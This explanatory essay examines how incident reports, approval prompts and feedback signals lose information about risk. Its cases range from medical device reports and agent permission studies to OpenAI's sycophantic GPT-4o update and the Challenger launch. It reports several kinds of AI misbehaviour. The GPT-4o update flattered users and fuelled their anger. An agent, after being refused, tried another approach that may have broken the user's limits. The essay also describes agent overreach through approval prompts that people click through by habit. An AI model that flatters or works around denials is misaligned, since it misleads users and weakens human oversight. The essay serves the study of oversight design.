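Free text also leaves things out. Tariq, Georgiou and Westbrook (2012), in *Medication incident reporting in residential aged care facilities*, spent 62 hours observing staff in three Australian care homes and interviewed people about how they reported mistakes with medicines. The form had tick boxes and space for a description, but no field for the incident's cause or its effect on the resident. Staff recorded little or nothing about either, although they could have included both in the description.

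Some of the tick boxes also caused trouble. A carer who forgot to sign for a dose might have given the medicine, or might have forgotten that too. The form treated a missing signature and a missed dose as separate types of error, with no good way to show that one might explain the other.

Managers also had to decipher handwritten narratives and condense them into a monthly summary, and each manager decided what to include. Headquarters staff saw the summaries but not the original reports, and they graphed only some types of error. By then, much of the detail in the narratives had been lost, and nobody at headquarters could tell what was missing.

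Tariq and colleagues therefore recommended more structure, including a checklist of common points of failure. Their argument about the labour of reading is weaker now that a language model can sort thousands of entries, as GPT-5.4 did with the stroke notes. But missing causes are still as much of a problem, because no model can extract a cause that the carer never wrote down.

The stroke registry gives some support for structured fields. Staff recorded 94.3% of recurrent strokes, and all recorded spasms of the blood vessels, only in those fields. They had no need to write these complications out again in the free text, so this doesn't prove that they would have forgotten them without a field. But anyone who had kept only the free text would have lost nearly all of them.

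Its record of deaths was also very consistent. The researchers found 1,088 mentions of a death in the free text. In 96.3% of these cases, staff had also recorded a death at that point by entering a 6 on a standard disability scale. The match was much better than in the device reports, probably because the question was simpler. The stroke doctors had to record only whether the patient was dead, while a device manufacturer also had to judge whether its product might be responsible.

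The same distinction could improve an approval form. The engineer can reliably answer a factual question such as "Did anyone tell you that these records might be needed?", but she may be unable or unwilling to make the judgement needed to answer "Is this deletion unsafe?" If the form has only the second question, she may well answer "no" and leave out the conversation about the audit.

### Reports about AI-enabled medical devices

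The evidence closest to AI oversight comes from the FDA's reports on devices that use AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 of these reports from 2010 to 2023. More than 98% of them concerned fewer than five devices, chiefly a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, so the reports provide little evidence about medical AI as a whole.

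Many of the structured fields were empty:

| Field | Missing for AI devices | Missing for devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| When it happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

Location matters particularly for AI, because a system that works well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients. The form had room for this information, but reporters either didn't have it or didn't enter it. The makers of the glucose monitor sometimes tried to find out more, but users refused to help or never replied.

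Reporters also put events in categories that didn't fit the narrative, and some of these mistakes made the device look worse than it was. Two of the 943 reports were categorized as "death". According to one narrative, the death was unrelated to the device, and in the other, the family saw no sign that the device was involved. Another report, categorized as "injury", concerned a heart scan that wrongly came back negative, but the manufacturer traced the mistake to a human analyst, not the software. The 2021 study of device deaths looked only for deaths filed under other categories, so its 17% figure doesn't show whether the database overcounts or undercounts deaths overall.

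Even with the narrative, readers often can't tell whether the AI was at fault. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports about devices that use AI and classified 25.2% as potentially related to the AI and 34.5% as having too little information to decide. A nurse who sees a wrong result on a screen usually can't tell whether the algorithm, the sensor or a colleague's typing produced it, so she can't give the cause in a narrative either.

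The available codes do little to distinguish AI problems from other software problems. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* describes the international scheme for classifying device problems, which has 27 top-level categories, one of which covers all software problems, from ordinary programs to AI systems. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, found that most regulators' databases don't mark which devices contain AI. To find the relevant reports, they had to start from products they already knew about and screen others with similar codes by hand.

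Near misses are rare in these reports too. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes an analysis of 266 safety events involving AI devices. Only 4% were near misses in which a user noticed the danger and stepped in, compared with 16% that involved harm to a patient. This may be because users seldom catch such errors, but the maternity interviews suggest that people who prevent harm often see no need to report it.

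Some AI failures would not show up in any report about a single event, however well written. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 have it. No individual result is clearly wrong, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. The fault becomes visible only when someone compares all 100 predictions with what happened. That comparison requires structured data, and written narratives would be a poor substitute.

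Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months on significant changes to a device's training data or to the conditions in which people use it. Meanwhile, the FDA is merging its separate reporting systems, including the one for devices, into a single platform meant to make the data better and more consistent. Consistent fields would make devices easier to compare, but they won't capture a problem with an algorithm unless somebody adds a place to report it.

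### What the new rules on AI incidents require

Laws written specifically for AI rely less on codes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four things that the reporting system must cover:

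- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain statement describing it;
- whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model.

Two of the four call for an explanation in words, so a developer can describe something that the legislators didn't foresee. But the definition of an incident is narrow and covers only a few kinds of serious event, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. An overseer who stops an agent in time will rarely have anything that qualifies.

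The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more detailed. Companies that sign it agree to report serious incidents involving their most powerful models, including the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it and an analysis of the root cause. They should also include any related patterns they have noticed, such as data on near misses. But a company has to supply those data only when it reports a serious incident, so it doesn't have to report a near miss that isn't followed by one.

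Under both sets of rules, the developer normally writes the report, just as manufacturers write most reports on medical devices. The person watching the AI at the time may have typed a comment, pressed a button or told a colleague. California also lets members of the public file reports, which gives an overseer another route if she thinks her employer's report left something out.

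## How people work around a format that is too narrow

People who fill in incident forms often leave things out. Others use the few signals they have to send messages the designers didn't plan for. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to play a video game in which they taught a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake.

### Training a robot cook with rewards

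Sophie could turn left or right, pick things up, put them down and use one object on another. To bake the cake, it had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The players could send Sophie only rewards, not instructions. They dragged the mouse to set each reward from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). They could also click on an object to show what the reward was about, but the learning program did not use that information.

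The program used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a score for every action in every situation. After each action, it updates that action's score:

new score = old score + 0.3 × (reward + 0.75 × best next score − old score)

The "best next score" is the highest score among the actions available in the new situation. The 0.3 sets how quickly scores change, and the 0.75 sets how much later rewards count. Sophie then generally takes the action with the highest score.

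Suppose all the scores are 0 and Sophie turns to face the shelf. A player clicks on the empty bowl there and sends a reward of 1, hoping that Sophie will pick it up. The formula raises the score for turning to the shelf from 0 to 0.3 and leaves the score for picking up the bowl at 0. Sophie is now more likely to turn to the shelf, but no more likely to pick up the bowl.

Fifteen of the 18 players rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf. They must have been trying to guide Sophie's next move, because an empty bowl on a shelf is not progress towards a cake. In interviews, many players said they had used object rewards this way. But the program treated the rewards as praise for the current state of the kitchen.

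Many players tried object rewards early on and later stopped using them. Some explained, correctly, that these rewards "did not seem to be working". On average, 69.8% of players' rewards were positive, and most players already gave more praise than criticism in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was doing much right. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that players wanted to encourage Sophie, or that they gave up on criticism because it had no visible effect. The formula treats encouragement like any other positive reward, so it raises the score of whatever Sophie has just done.

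All but one of the players still managed to teach Sophie the task, but the narrow format seemed to slow them down. In a second study, Thomaz and Breazeal added a guidance button that let players point out the object Sophie should deal with next. The average number of training trials fell from 28.5 to 14.6, and the average number of actions from 816 to 368. The researchers recruited the 11 players with the button separately from the 17 in the comparison group, so differences between the groups may explain some of the improvement. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, a summary of the project, concludes that an agent learns faster when its design takes advantage of how people tend to teach. With the button, players no longer had to use one signal for two purposes, though they still could not explain anything at length.

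### Four responses to a narrow format

Sophie's players overloaded the reward signal, meaning that they used it for something it wasn't designed to express. When that failed, some of them fell silent. People also give dummy answers, which they enter only to get past a required field, and approve things out of habit. The engineer with the old customer table could do any of these:

| Response | What the engineer does | What the record says if taken literally |
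|---|---|---|
| Overloaded signal | Rejects the deletion because she wants the agent to ask finance first | The deletion was wrong |
| Silence | Stops mentioning doubts because nothing happened last time | She has no doubts |
| Dummy answer | Picks "technical error" because the form requires a reason | The agent made a technical error |
| Habitual approval | Clicks "allow" without reading the request | She judged the deletion acceptable |

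The effect on training depends on how the developer handles each record. In Sophie's game, silence after an action counted as a reward of 0. In pairwise comparisons, a rater who skips a question usually leaves no record, so the reward model learns only from people who were willing to choose.

If most overseers reject deletions when they mean "ask first", an agent trained on their answers will propose fewer deletions but won't learn to ask first.

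### The Coordinator's message labels

In the 1980s, Terry Winograd, Fernando Flores and their colleagues developed the Coordinator, an e-mail program based on speech act theory, which treats speaking as a way of doing things, such as making a request or a promise. Senders had to choose a purpose for each message from a short list. They then typed the message and entered how it related in time to earlier and expected messages. The program could then track people's commitments and warn them when something was about to go wrong.

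Because of the labels, the Coordinator did not have to interpret ordinary language, which computers of the time did badly. But users often treated it as ordinary e-mail. Choosing a label took effort and forced people to be explicit too early, which are two of the reasons Shipman and Marshall give for why people resist formal input. If someone labelled a passing remark a "request" just to send it, the program would still treat it as a real request that needed a commitment.

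Suchman (1993) argued in *Do Categories Have Politics?* that people often work out what they mean during a conversation, partly in response to the listener, so a sender may not have a definite intention to report. When the engineer writes "Does anyone still need these tables?", she might just be making conversation. If someone in finance replies that an auditor is coming, her message becomes a request for advice.

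Suchman also thought the labels were a means of controlling staff. The program kept a record in categories the staff had not chosen, and people could later use that record to hold each other to account. She compared this with the sociologist Harvey Sacks's account of teenagers who called themselves "hotrodders" instead of accepting the categories adults gave them. On this view, refusing imposed categories is a form of resistance, so people who used the Coordinator as ordinary e-mail may have understood it perfectly well.

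Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, replied with a story about his grandfather, who started a small business and kept the takings in his pocket, which worked while he had one or two employees. As the business grew, he needed proper accounts, partly because the tax authorities wanted more than his memory. Winograd thought large organisations needed explicit records of requests and promises for the same reason. The Coordinator's categories were a tool for keeping track of commitments, much as a ledger keeps track of money, and he denied that they were meant as a complete account of human communication.

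He conceded to Suchman that explicit labels suit some situations better than others, that the people who do the work have to help design them, and that it is dangerous to believe any set of labels captures everything that matters to people. He reported much more success with engineers managing design changes in a large factory than with researchers at a telecommunications laboratory. He generally expected people to welcome explicit structure where it replaced a jumble of paper forms and to resent it where it replaced ordinary e-mail.

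Suchman (1995), in *Speech Acts and Voices*, answered that the designers of such systems are also designing the life of the organisations that use them. Winograd's concessions come close to accepting this. His ledger works well because a payment is already a number before anyone writes it down. An approval prompt that asks an engineer to confirm a monthly fee is much like a ledger entry. But when the prompt is about deleting the customer table, she needs to say something closer to the informal talk of Winograd's researchers.

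### Forms that staff must complete

Users of the Coordinator could ignore the labels' meanings and still send their messages. Social workers in England had less freedom with the Integrated Children's System, which required them to fill in electronic forms about the children they assessed. The government specified the forms, and teams had deadlines for finishing assessments. White, Wastell and colleagues observed how children's services used the system and reported in *When policy o'erleaps itself* (2010) that it disrupted social workers' work, encouraged unsafe practices and provoked growing resistance.

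A social worker needs to explain how a family's problems fit together, but the forms split that account into separate boxes. A manager reading a completed form could not tell whether the social worker had thought about each box or written just enough to finish on time. Social workers faced the forms and deadlines together, so the fieldwork can't separate their effects. Overseers of AI systems may face the same combination if a company requires a reason for every rejection and sets an hourly case target.

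Dummy answers can be very common when people are paid to complete a form. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed software developers about AI coding agents and offered six dollars for a valid response. They removed incomplete, duplicate and other obviously unusable submissions, then rejected 251 of the remaining 461 because the respondents had finished in under 13 minutes, when the survey was designed to take 20 to 30. In a later check, they found a respondent who had given identical ratings throughout five blocks of questions and whose written answer began "A strong survey response would be:".

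These respondents probably wanted the money and were not struggling to express a difficult thought. Some may have been bots, and a few may have been genuine respondents who work fast. But a developer who pays annotators by the task creates a similar financial incentive. If Wu and colleagues had taken all 461 submissions literally, more than half of their data would have come from people or programs they had good reason to distrust.

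### Approval prompts for AI agents

Habitual approval is the best-documented of the four responses among people who oversee AI agents. When Anthropic published *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the coding agent Claude Code asked for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. The post defines "approval fatigue" as people no longer paying close attention to what they are approving.

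According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high rate alone doesn't show that people are careless. But the company also ran a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, in which it replaced the text of one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

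The testers knew that nothing of their own was at risk, and people may be more careful with their own work. The decline over a session may also be partly due to people who click quickly getting through more prompts. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automated replacement for the prompts. Even if careful users catch several times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they will still miss many.

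Such an approval gives a developer little information about whether a command is safe. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 commands, of which 100 are dangerous, and people approve 98% of the safe ones and, like the testers, 86.4% of the dangerous ones. They approve 9,702 safe commands and 86 dangerous ones. About 0.9% of the approved commands are then dangerous, compared with 1% of all the commands. A program that treats each approval as a careful safety check will greatly underestimate the risk that an approved command is dangerous.

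The yes-or-no format is only one reason that decisions about single commands carry little information. Claude Code also asks people to approve plans, and they reject 39% of those. A decision about a plan therefore carries about 0.96 bits on average, compared with about 0.19 for a decision about a single command. Plans may need changing more often than commands, but a plan also describes what the agent is trying to achieve, which an overseer can compare with what she wanted.

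A typical command prompt gives her much less information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews how agents ask for approval and finds that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run the script "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Because the study covers only reported problems, it doesn't show how common unclear prompts or automatic approval are in ordinary use.

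### Who approves without looking

Many developers who review their agents' code carefully still approve some actions without close review. Of the 203 developers whose responses passed Wu and colleagues' checks, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who had not, by 70% to 43%. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear about and how many actions they approve.

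Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve several types of risky action, including destructive commands, without careful review. Wu and colleagues suggest that inspecting the changes gives people something concrete to check before they approve.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use agents at work and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default and 33.6% had become less careful over time. 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but then "stopped caring" because the requests all looked alike. Another often approved without much thought because of a deadline. These are self-reports, so they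 probably understate the problem.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that a tool should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. This matters for tools that use past decisions to learn which actions to allow. If the engineer has approved forty deletions in a hurry, such a tool may stop asking her about deletions and never show her the request to delete the customer table.

### Habit or earned trust

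An approval rate can also rise because the agent is getting better. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of habit among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. They divided each person's reviews, in order, into ten equal stages. Between the first stage and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

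Approval rates for code written by people fell in the same projects over the same months, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. The agents' later submissions were no smaller than their earlier ones, so size doesn't explain the rise in approvals of their code. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload best explains the rise, since reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on, and several of the agents received updates during the study. Without a measure of the code's quality, we can't tell how much of the rise came from habit and how much from deserved trust.

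The reviewers had plenty of room for comments, unlike an engineer with three buttons, and they still wrote less as time went on.

Giving people a more expressive way to set limits may not prevent habitual approval either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares three ways for people to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. One group allowed or denied each action, a second answered only when the assistant was unsure, and a third wrote standing rules beforehand. Salerno and colleagues report that the rules blocked the least overreach. People had set most of their rules to "ask", so they still got the same kind of prompt, and they then approved most of the actions that went too far.

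Better displays have had mixed results as well. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new interface that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made. The 12 participants found errors faster, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. In an earlier study by the same researchers, people often changed their minds about what counted as a correct result while the agent was working, so an approval at the start of a task may be a poor guide to what the overseer wants by the end.

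### What a denial means

People who do read the prompts can still answer only with the buttons. One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests from an agent that was fixing a bug. The agent eventually stopped asking and tried another approach, and he could not tell whether it stayed within the limits he had tried to set.

One user may have wanted to rule out the whole approach, but the software recorded only that he had refused particular actions. Salerno and colleagues give the example of a user who denies an agent access to a file of passwords. The user may mean "don't open this file" or "don't do anything that needs my password". An agent that assumes the first meaning will look for the password elsewhere, while one that assumes the second may give up on a task it could have completed safely. Separate buttons for the two meanings would remove this ambiguity, as the guidance button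 did for Sophie's players.

Some companies now send fewer decisions to people. In August 2026, Anthropic began making an automated check the default for many Claude Code users. In its test, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The commands in the test were recognizably dangerous from their text alone, whereas deleting the customer table is risky because of a conversation the engineer once had. An automated check might block the deletion as irreversible, but it could not take the audit into account unless somebody had given it that information.

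### Old habits from a familiar screen

The look of an interface can also influence what people think their job is. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 12 people who had experience marking students' work. The participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer again themselves, although they were free to choose another approach and later agreed that this one was inefficient. One explained that "because of the formatting of the answers, I reverted to old habits". This is one person's explanation, and the researchers did not test a different layout.

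When the participants designed their own interfaces, two of the four groups left out the accept-or-reject choice for each answer and kept only a button to finish the task. This could free an overseer to look for patterns, such as the AI system being too strict with unusual answers. But once she presses "finish", an answer she checked and agreed with has the same record as one she never opened. A developer who wants to train on her decisions would also need to record which answers she looked at.

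### When approvals become training data

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that habitual approval can reinforce itself. If a developer counts approvals as evidence of success, training will favour whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These outputs make problems harder to notice, so people approve even more. They argue that this could happen but do not measure it, though something similar occurred when thumbs-up data contributed to an overly flattering update of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

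Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking approvals against an independent measure of overseers' attention. One method is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the overseer catches them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. A developer could then give less weight to approvals from sessions in which the overseer missed a planted error. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are also a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results to judge staff. Overseers who suspect this may start rejecting anything unusual to protect themselves, which would give the reject button yet another meaning.

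## How objections that cannot be quantified lose to metrics

OpenAI released the overly flattering GPT-4o update even though some of its own testers had noticed that something was wrong and had said so, in their own words, before the launch. But they had only a feeling to report, and the company also had figures that looked good.

### The April 2025 update

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each new version went through four kinds of review:

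- Offline evaluations measure how well the model does on fixed sets of tasks, such as mathematics, coding and chat.
- In spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced model designers talk to the model and judge how it behaves.
- Safety evaluations can block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users.
- A/B tests give the new version to a small number of users and look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.

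In April, OpenAI's offline evaluations of an update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and it chose to launch.

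The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see the problem, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. It has since described the launch as "the wrong call".

OpenAI's staff don't all agree on how vague the warning was. The company wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) of the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Three of them said that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a chat channel before the launch to discuss the model's sycophancy. These accounts could both be true if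 the team discussed the problem internally but left it out of the test results. If the three employees are right, the testers could name their concern but had no measurement of it.

Metrics may also have influenced the rollback. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the March version the company had just restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to return to an earlier version because the March one had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding.

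### Thumbs as a reward and as a test

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data twice, first to train the model and then to help decide whether to launch it.

In training, the model learns from several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs. Suppose the total reward is

reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × thumbs score

where w is the weight on the thumbs. In an invented example, a frank answer has a main score of 0.8 and a thumbs score of 0.5, while a flattering answer has 0.6 and 0.9.

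| Weight on thumbs | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Once the weight passes one-third, training favours the flattering answer, although neither answer has changed and the frank one still has the higher main score. OpenAI gives a similar explanation. It believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and thought other changes, including one to the model's memory of past chats, may have contributed.

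The A/B test then counted users' thumbs ratings again. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the test counts this as an improvement. A larger test would have measured more precisely how much people liked the new version, but not whether they liked it for its accuracy or its compliments. The test may have measured users' preferences correctly. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the test preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back daily. The complaints after the launch came from the most vocal users, and the average user may have been happy.

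Thumbs ratings need one remedy in training and another in launch decisions. Giving them less weight in training would have produced a less flattering model, but a different bad model could still do well in an A/B test. Giving the testers more say would have stopped this launch without changing what training rewards.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did next

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch. It would do so based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give spot checks more weight in the final decision and sometimes let volunteers try a model early and comment on it directly.

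OpenAI responded in part by adding tests for sycophancy. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which was less validating and which outside experts found safer. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the episode, objects that OpenAI "only test for particular things, not for worrisome things in general". A sycophancy test can catch another sycophantic model, but it can't catch a fault that testers notice before anyone has named it.

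OpenAI also moved the Model Behavior team under the head of post-training, the stage that includes training on human feedback, according to *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality*. This could bring the testers' concerns into training earlier, but it could also make it harder for them to object, because their manager is responsible for the models they judge.

In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe many changes to the product, but no launch that OpenAI stopped because of a concern it could not measure. The company could easily have kept such a decision private.

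### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Engineers had argued against launching the night before. Their testimony to the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, shows in detail how an objection can be overruled.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. At ignition, an O-ring had to move into place within a fraction of a second to keep hot gas from escaping. Cold stiffens the rubber and slows it down. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, compared sealing a joint with a cold O-ring to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. The forecast for the launch was 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C),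 and on that flight gas had got past the first seal and left an arc of jet-black grease.

In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F. Boisjoly was asked to quantify his concerns. "I couldn't quantify it," he testified. "I had no data to quantify it." He could only say that the cold was "away from goodness". Somebody pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly had inspected the parts himself and replied that the colder flight had leaked much more, but he had no further data. He had been trying since October to get measurements of how well cold O-rings spring back.

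NASA's managers had reasons for doubt. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who opposed the launch, told the commission that "a lot of the data was inconclusive", because the second-worst leak of its kind had occurred at about the highest launch temperature. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran NASA's booster project, objected to setting a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it.

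Thiokol's staff then left the call for about half an hour. A senior manager asked Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When the company came back on the line, it recommended launching.

Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That night it had to show the opposite, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". Nobody could have proved it, because an engineer who correctly warns that a cold joint fails one time in six still can't show that it will fail tomorrow.

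The officials with the final say never heard about the argument. Mulloy said he had not told them because no launch rule covered the temperature of the joints, so there was no violation to report. On the morning of the launch, an inspection team measured about 8°F (−13°C) near the bottom of the right-hand booster, the one that later failed. The team didn't report it because no rule covered surface temperatures either. As with the FDA's device reports, the category of a problem influenced who heard about it.

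### What counted as an argument at NASA

After years in the commission's archive, the sociologist Diane Vaughan came to disagree with its findings. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she argues that the managers had followed NASA's rules rather than broken them. When O-rings came back damaged, engineers analysed the damage, set a numerical standard for how much was acceptable, and flew again. Each successful flight turned the standard into a precedent. Boisjoly and his colleagues had helped write these analyses, so on the night before the launch they were arguing against their own earlier figures.

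NASA's official categories had also made strong words sound routine. In 1985 Boisjoly warned in a memo of a "catastrophe", which the commission took as a strong warning. But at NASA the word was also an official category that covered more than 700 shuttle parts, and Vaughan found that colleagues read it as routine. To tell each other they were really worried, they talked about having "a bad day". Reviews also lost detail as they moved up, from thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level to two pages and ten minutes at the top.

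The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had earlier brought about a two-month delay, so NASA did not simply ignore them. Vaughan writes in *System Effects* that NASA always stopped flights to fix a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not to fully study ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. For an objection to succeed, the problem had to look like a clear threat, and the O-ring data showed one only to people who already knew what to look for.

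During the call, the engineers argued mainly about flights on which O-rings had been damaged. Flights without damage were also needed to show whether damage was more common on cold flights than on warm ones. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, the statistician Edward Tufte argues that showing all the flights would probably have changed the decision. *Tufte and the Morton Thiokol Engineers on the Challenger* (2002) replies that the engineers had tried to find the launch temperatures of all the flights but did not have them.

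### How the two warnings differ

Thiokol's engineers could name the part they were worried about, explain how it might fail and say when it would be safe to launch. They also had a number, 53°F, but it was only the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight, and the people on the call also discussed two ground tests which suggested that an O-ring could work at 30°F (−1°C). OpenAI's testers, according to the company, could say only that the model felt wrong. A skilled interviewer might have learned more from them, as Ferrari's analyst did from his customers, but Boisjoly had already presented everything he had.

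The objectors also differed in formal power. NASA would not launch against Thiokol's recommendation, so the engineers lost when their own managers overruled them. OpenAI's testers had no comparable veto. OpenAI could also restore an earlier version of its model within days, although some users may already have been harmed. A company that can quickly notice damage and undo its decision has less reason to act on a weak warning.

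### Warnings that proved wrong

We know about both warnings because they proved right. Vague warnings that come to nothing rarely lead to an inquiry, so nobody counted them.

On the morning of the Challenger launch, ice had formed on the launch tower, and Rockwell, which built the shuttle itself, told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight. The NASA official in charge remembered Rockwell describing the ice as a small additional "but unquantifiable" risk. NASA's engineers had calculated that falling ice would miss the shuttle, and the launch went ahead. The Presidential Commission called this decision questionable but found that the ice did not cause the accident. McDonald had also cited the ice as a reason to cancel the launch, along with high seas where ships were waiting to recover the boosters and his better-known objection about the O-rings.

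The investigation was also selective about witnesses, which made the engineers look more united than they were. Vaughan found that 15 working engineers took part in the teleconference, but the commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch.

The same caution applies to AI models. Interconnects AI called the GPT-4o update "far from the first weird vibes release in recent times". If many releases feel strange but few cause serious trouble, a strange feeling is weak evidence that a release will cause serious trouble.

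An invented example shows how much the missing cases matter. Two companies each release 200 models, and 10 of each company's models turn out badly. Their testers are equally good at spotting the bad models, but the second company's testers worry more about the good ones.

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Bad releases that testers warned about | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Good releases that testers warned about | 19 of 190 | 95 of 190 |
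| Share of warnings that proved right | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 101 (6%) |

A journalist could write the same six stories about ignored warnings at either company, but at the second company a warning raises the chance of a bad release only from 5% to 6%.

How high the chance must be depends on what is at stake. If a delay would allow the company to find and fix the fault, delaying is worthwhile when

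chance of a bad release > cost of delay / cost of a bad release

At the first company, a warning justifies a delay if a bad release costs more than about 4 times as much as the delay. At the second, the threshold is about 17 times. Losing a shuttle and its crew is far more than 17 times as bad as delaying a launch, so even a fairly unreliable warning could have justified waiting for a warmer day.

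### The case for asking objectors for evidence

Organisations have good reasons to ask for more than a feeling. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle that came back with some unexpected problem after every mission, and NASA could not have flown it if any unexplained worry could stop a launch. People may also object to a change because they are used to the old version. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend, although experts judged it safer. A tester could dislike a new tone for equally personal reasons.

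A veto that needs no evidence is also easy to abuse, and nobody can check whether the person using it has good judgement. Boisjoly himself accepted that managers may listen to an engineer and then overrule them.

But a company can ask for evidence that the objector is able to give. OpenAI could have asked its testers to mark the replies that felt wrong, then shown these to colleagues alongside replies from the old version, without revealing which was which. If the colleagues had picked out the same replies, the company would have had something to investigate, possibly within a day. It could also have asked the people in favour of launching whether their figures would look any different if the testers were right. For sycophancy the answer was no, because OpenAI had no test for it and the A/B test rewarded it, so the good results were not evidence that the testers were wrong.

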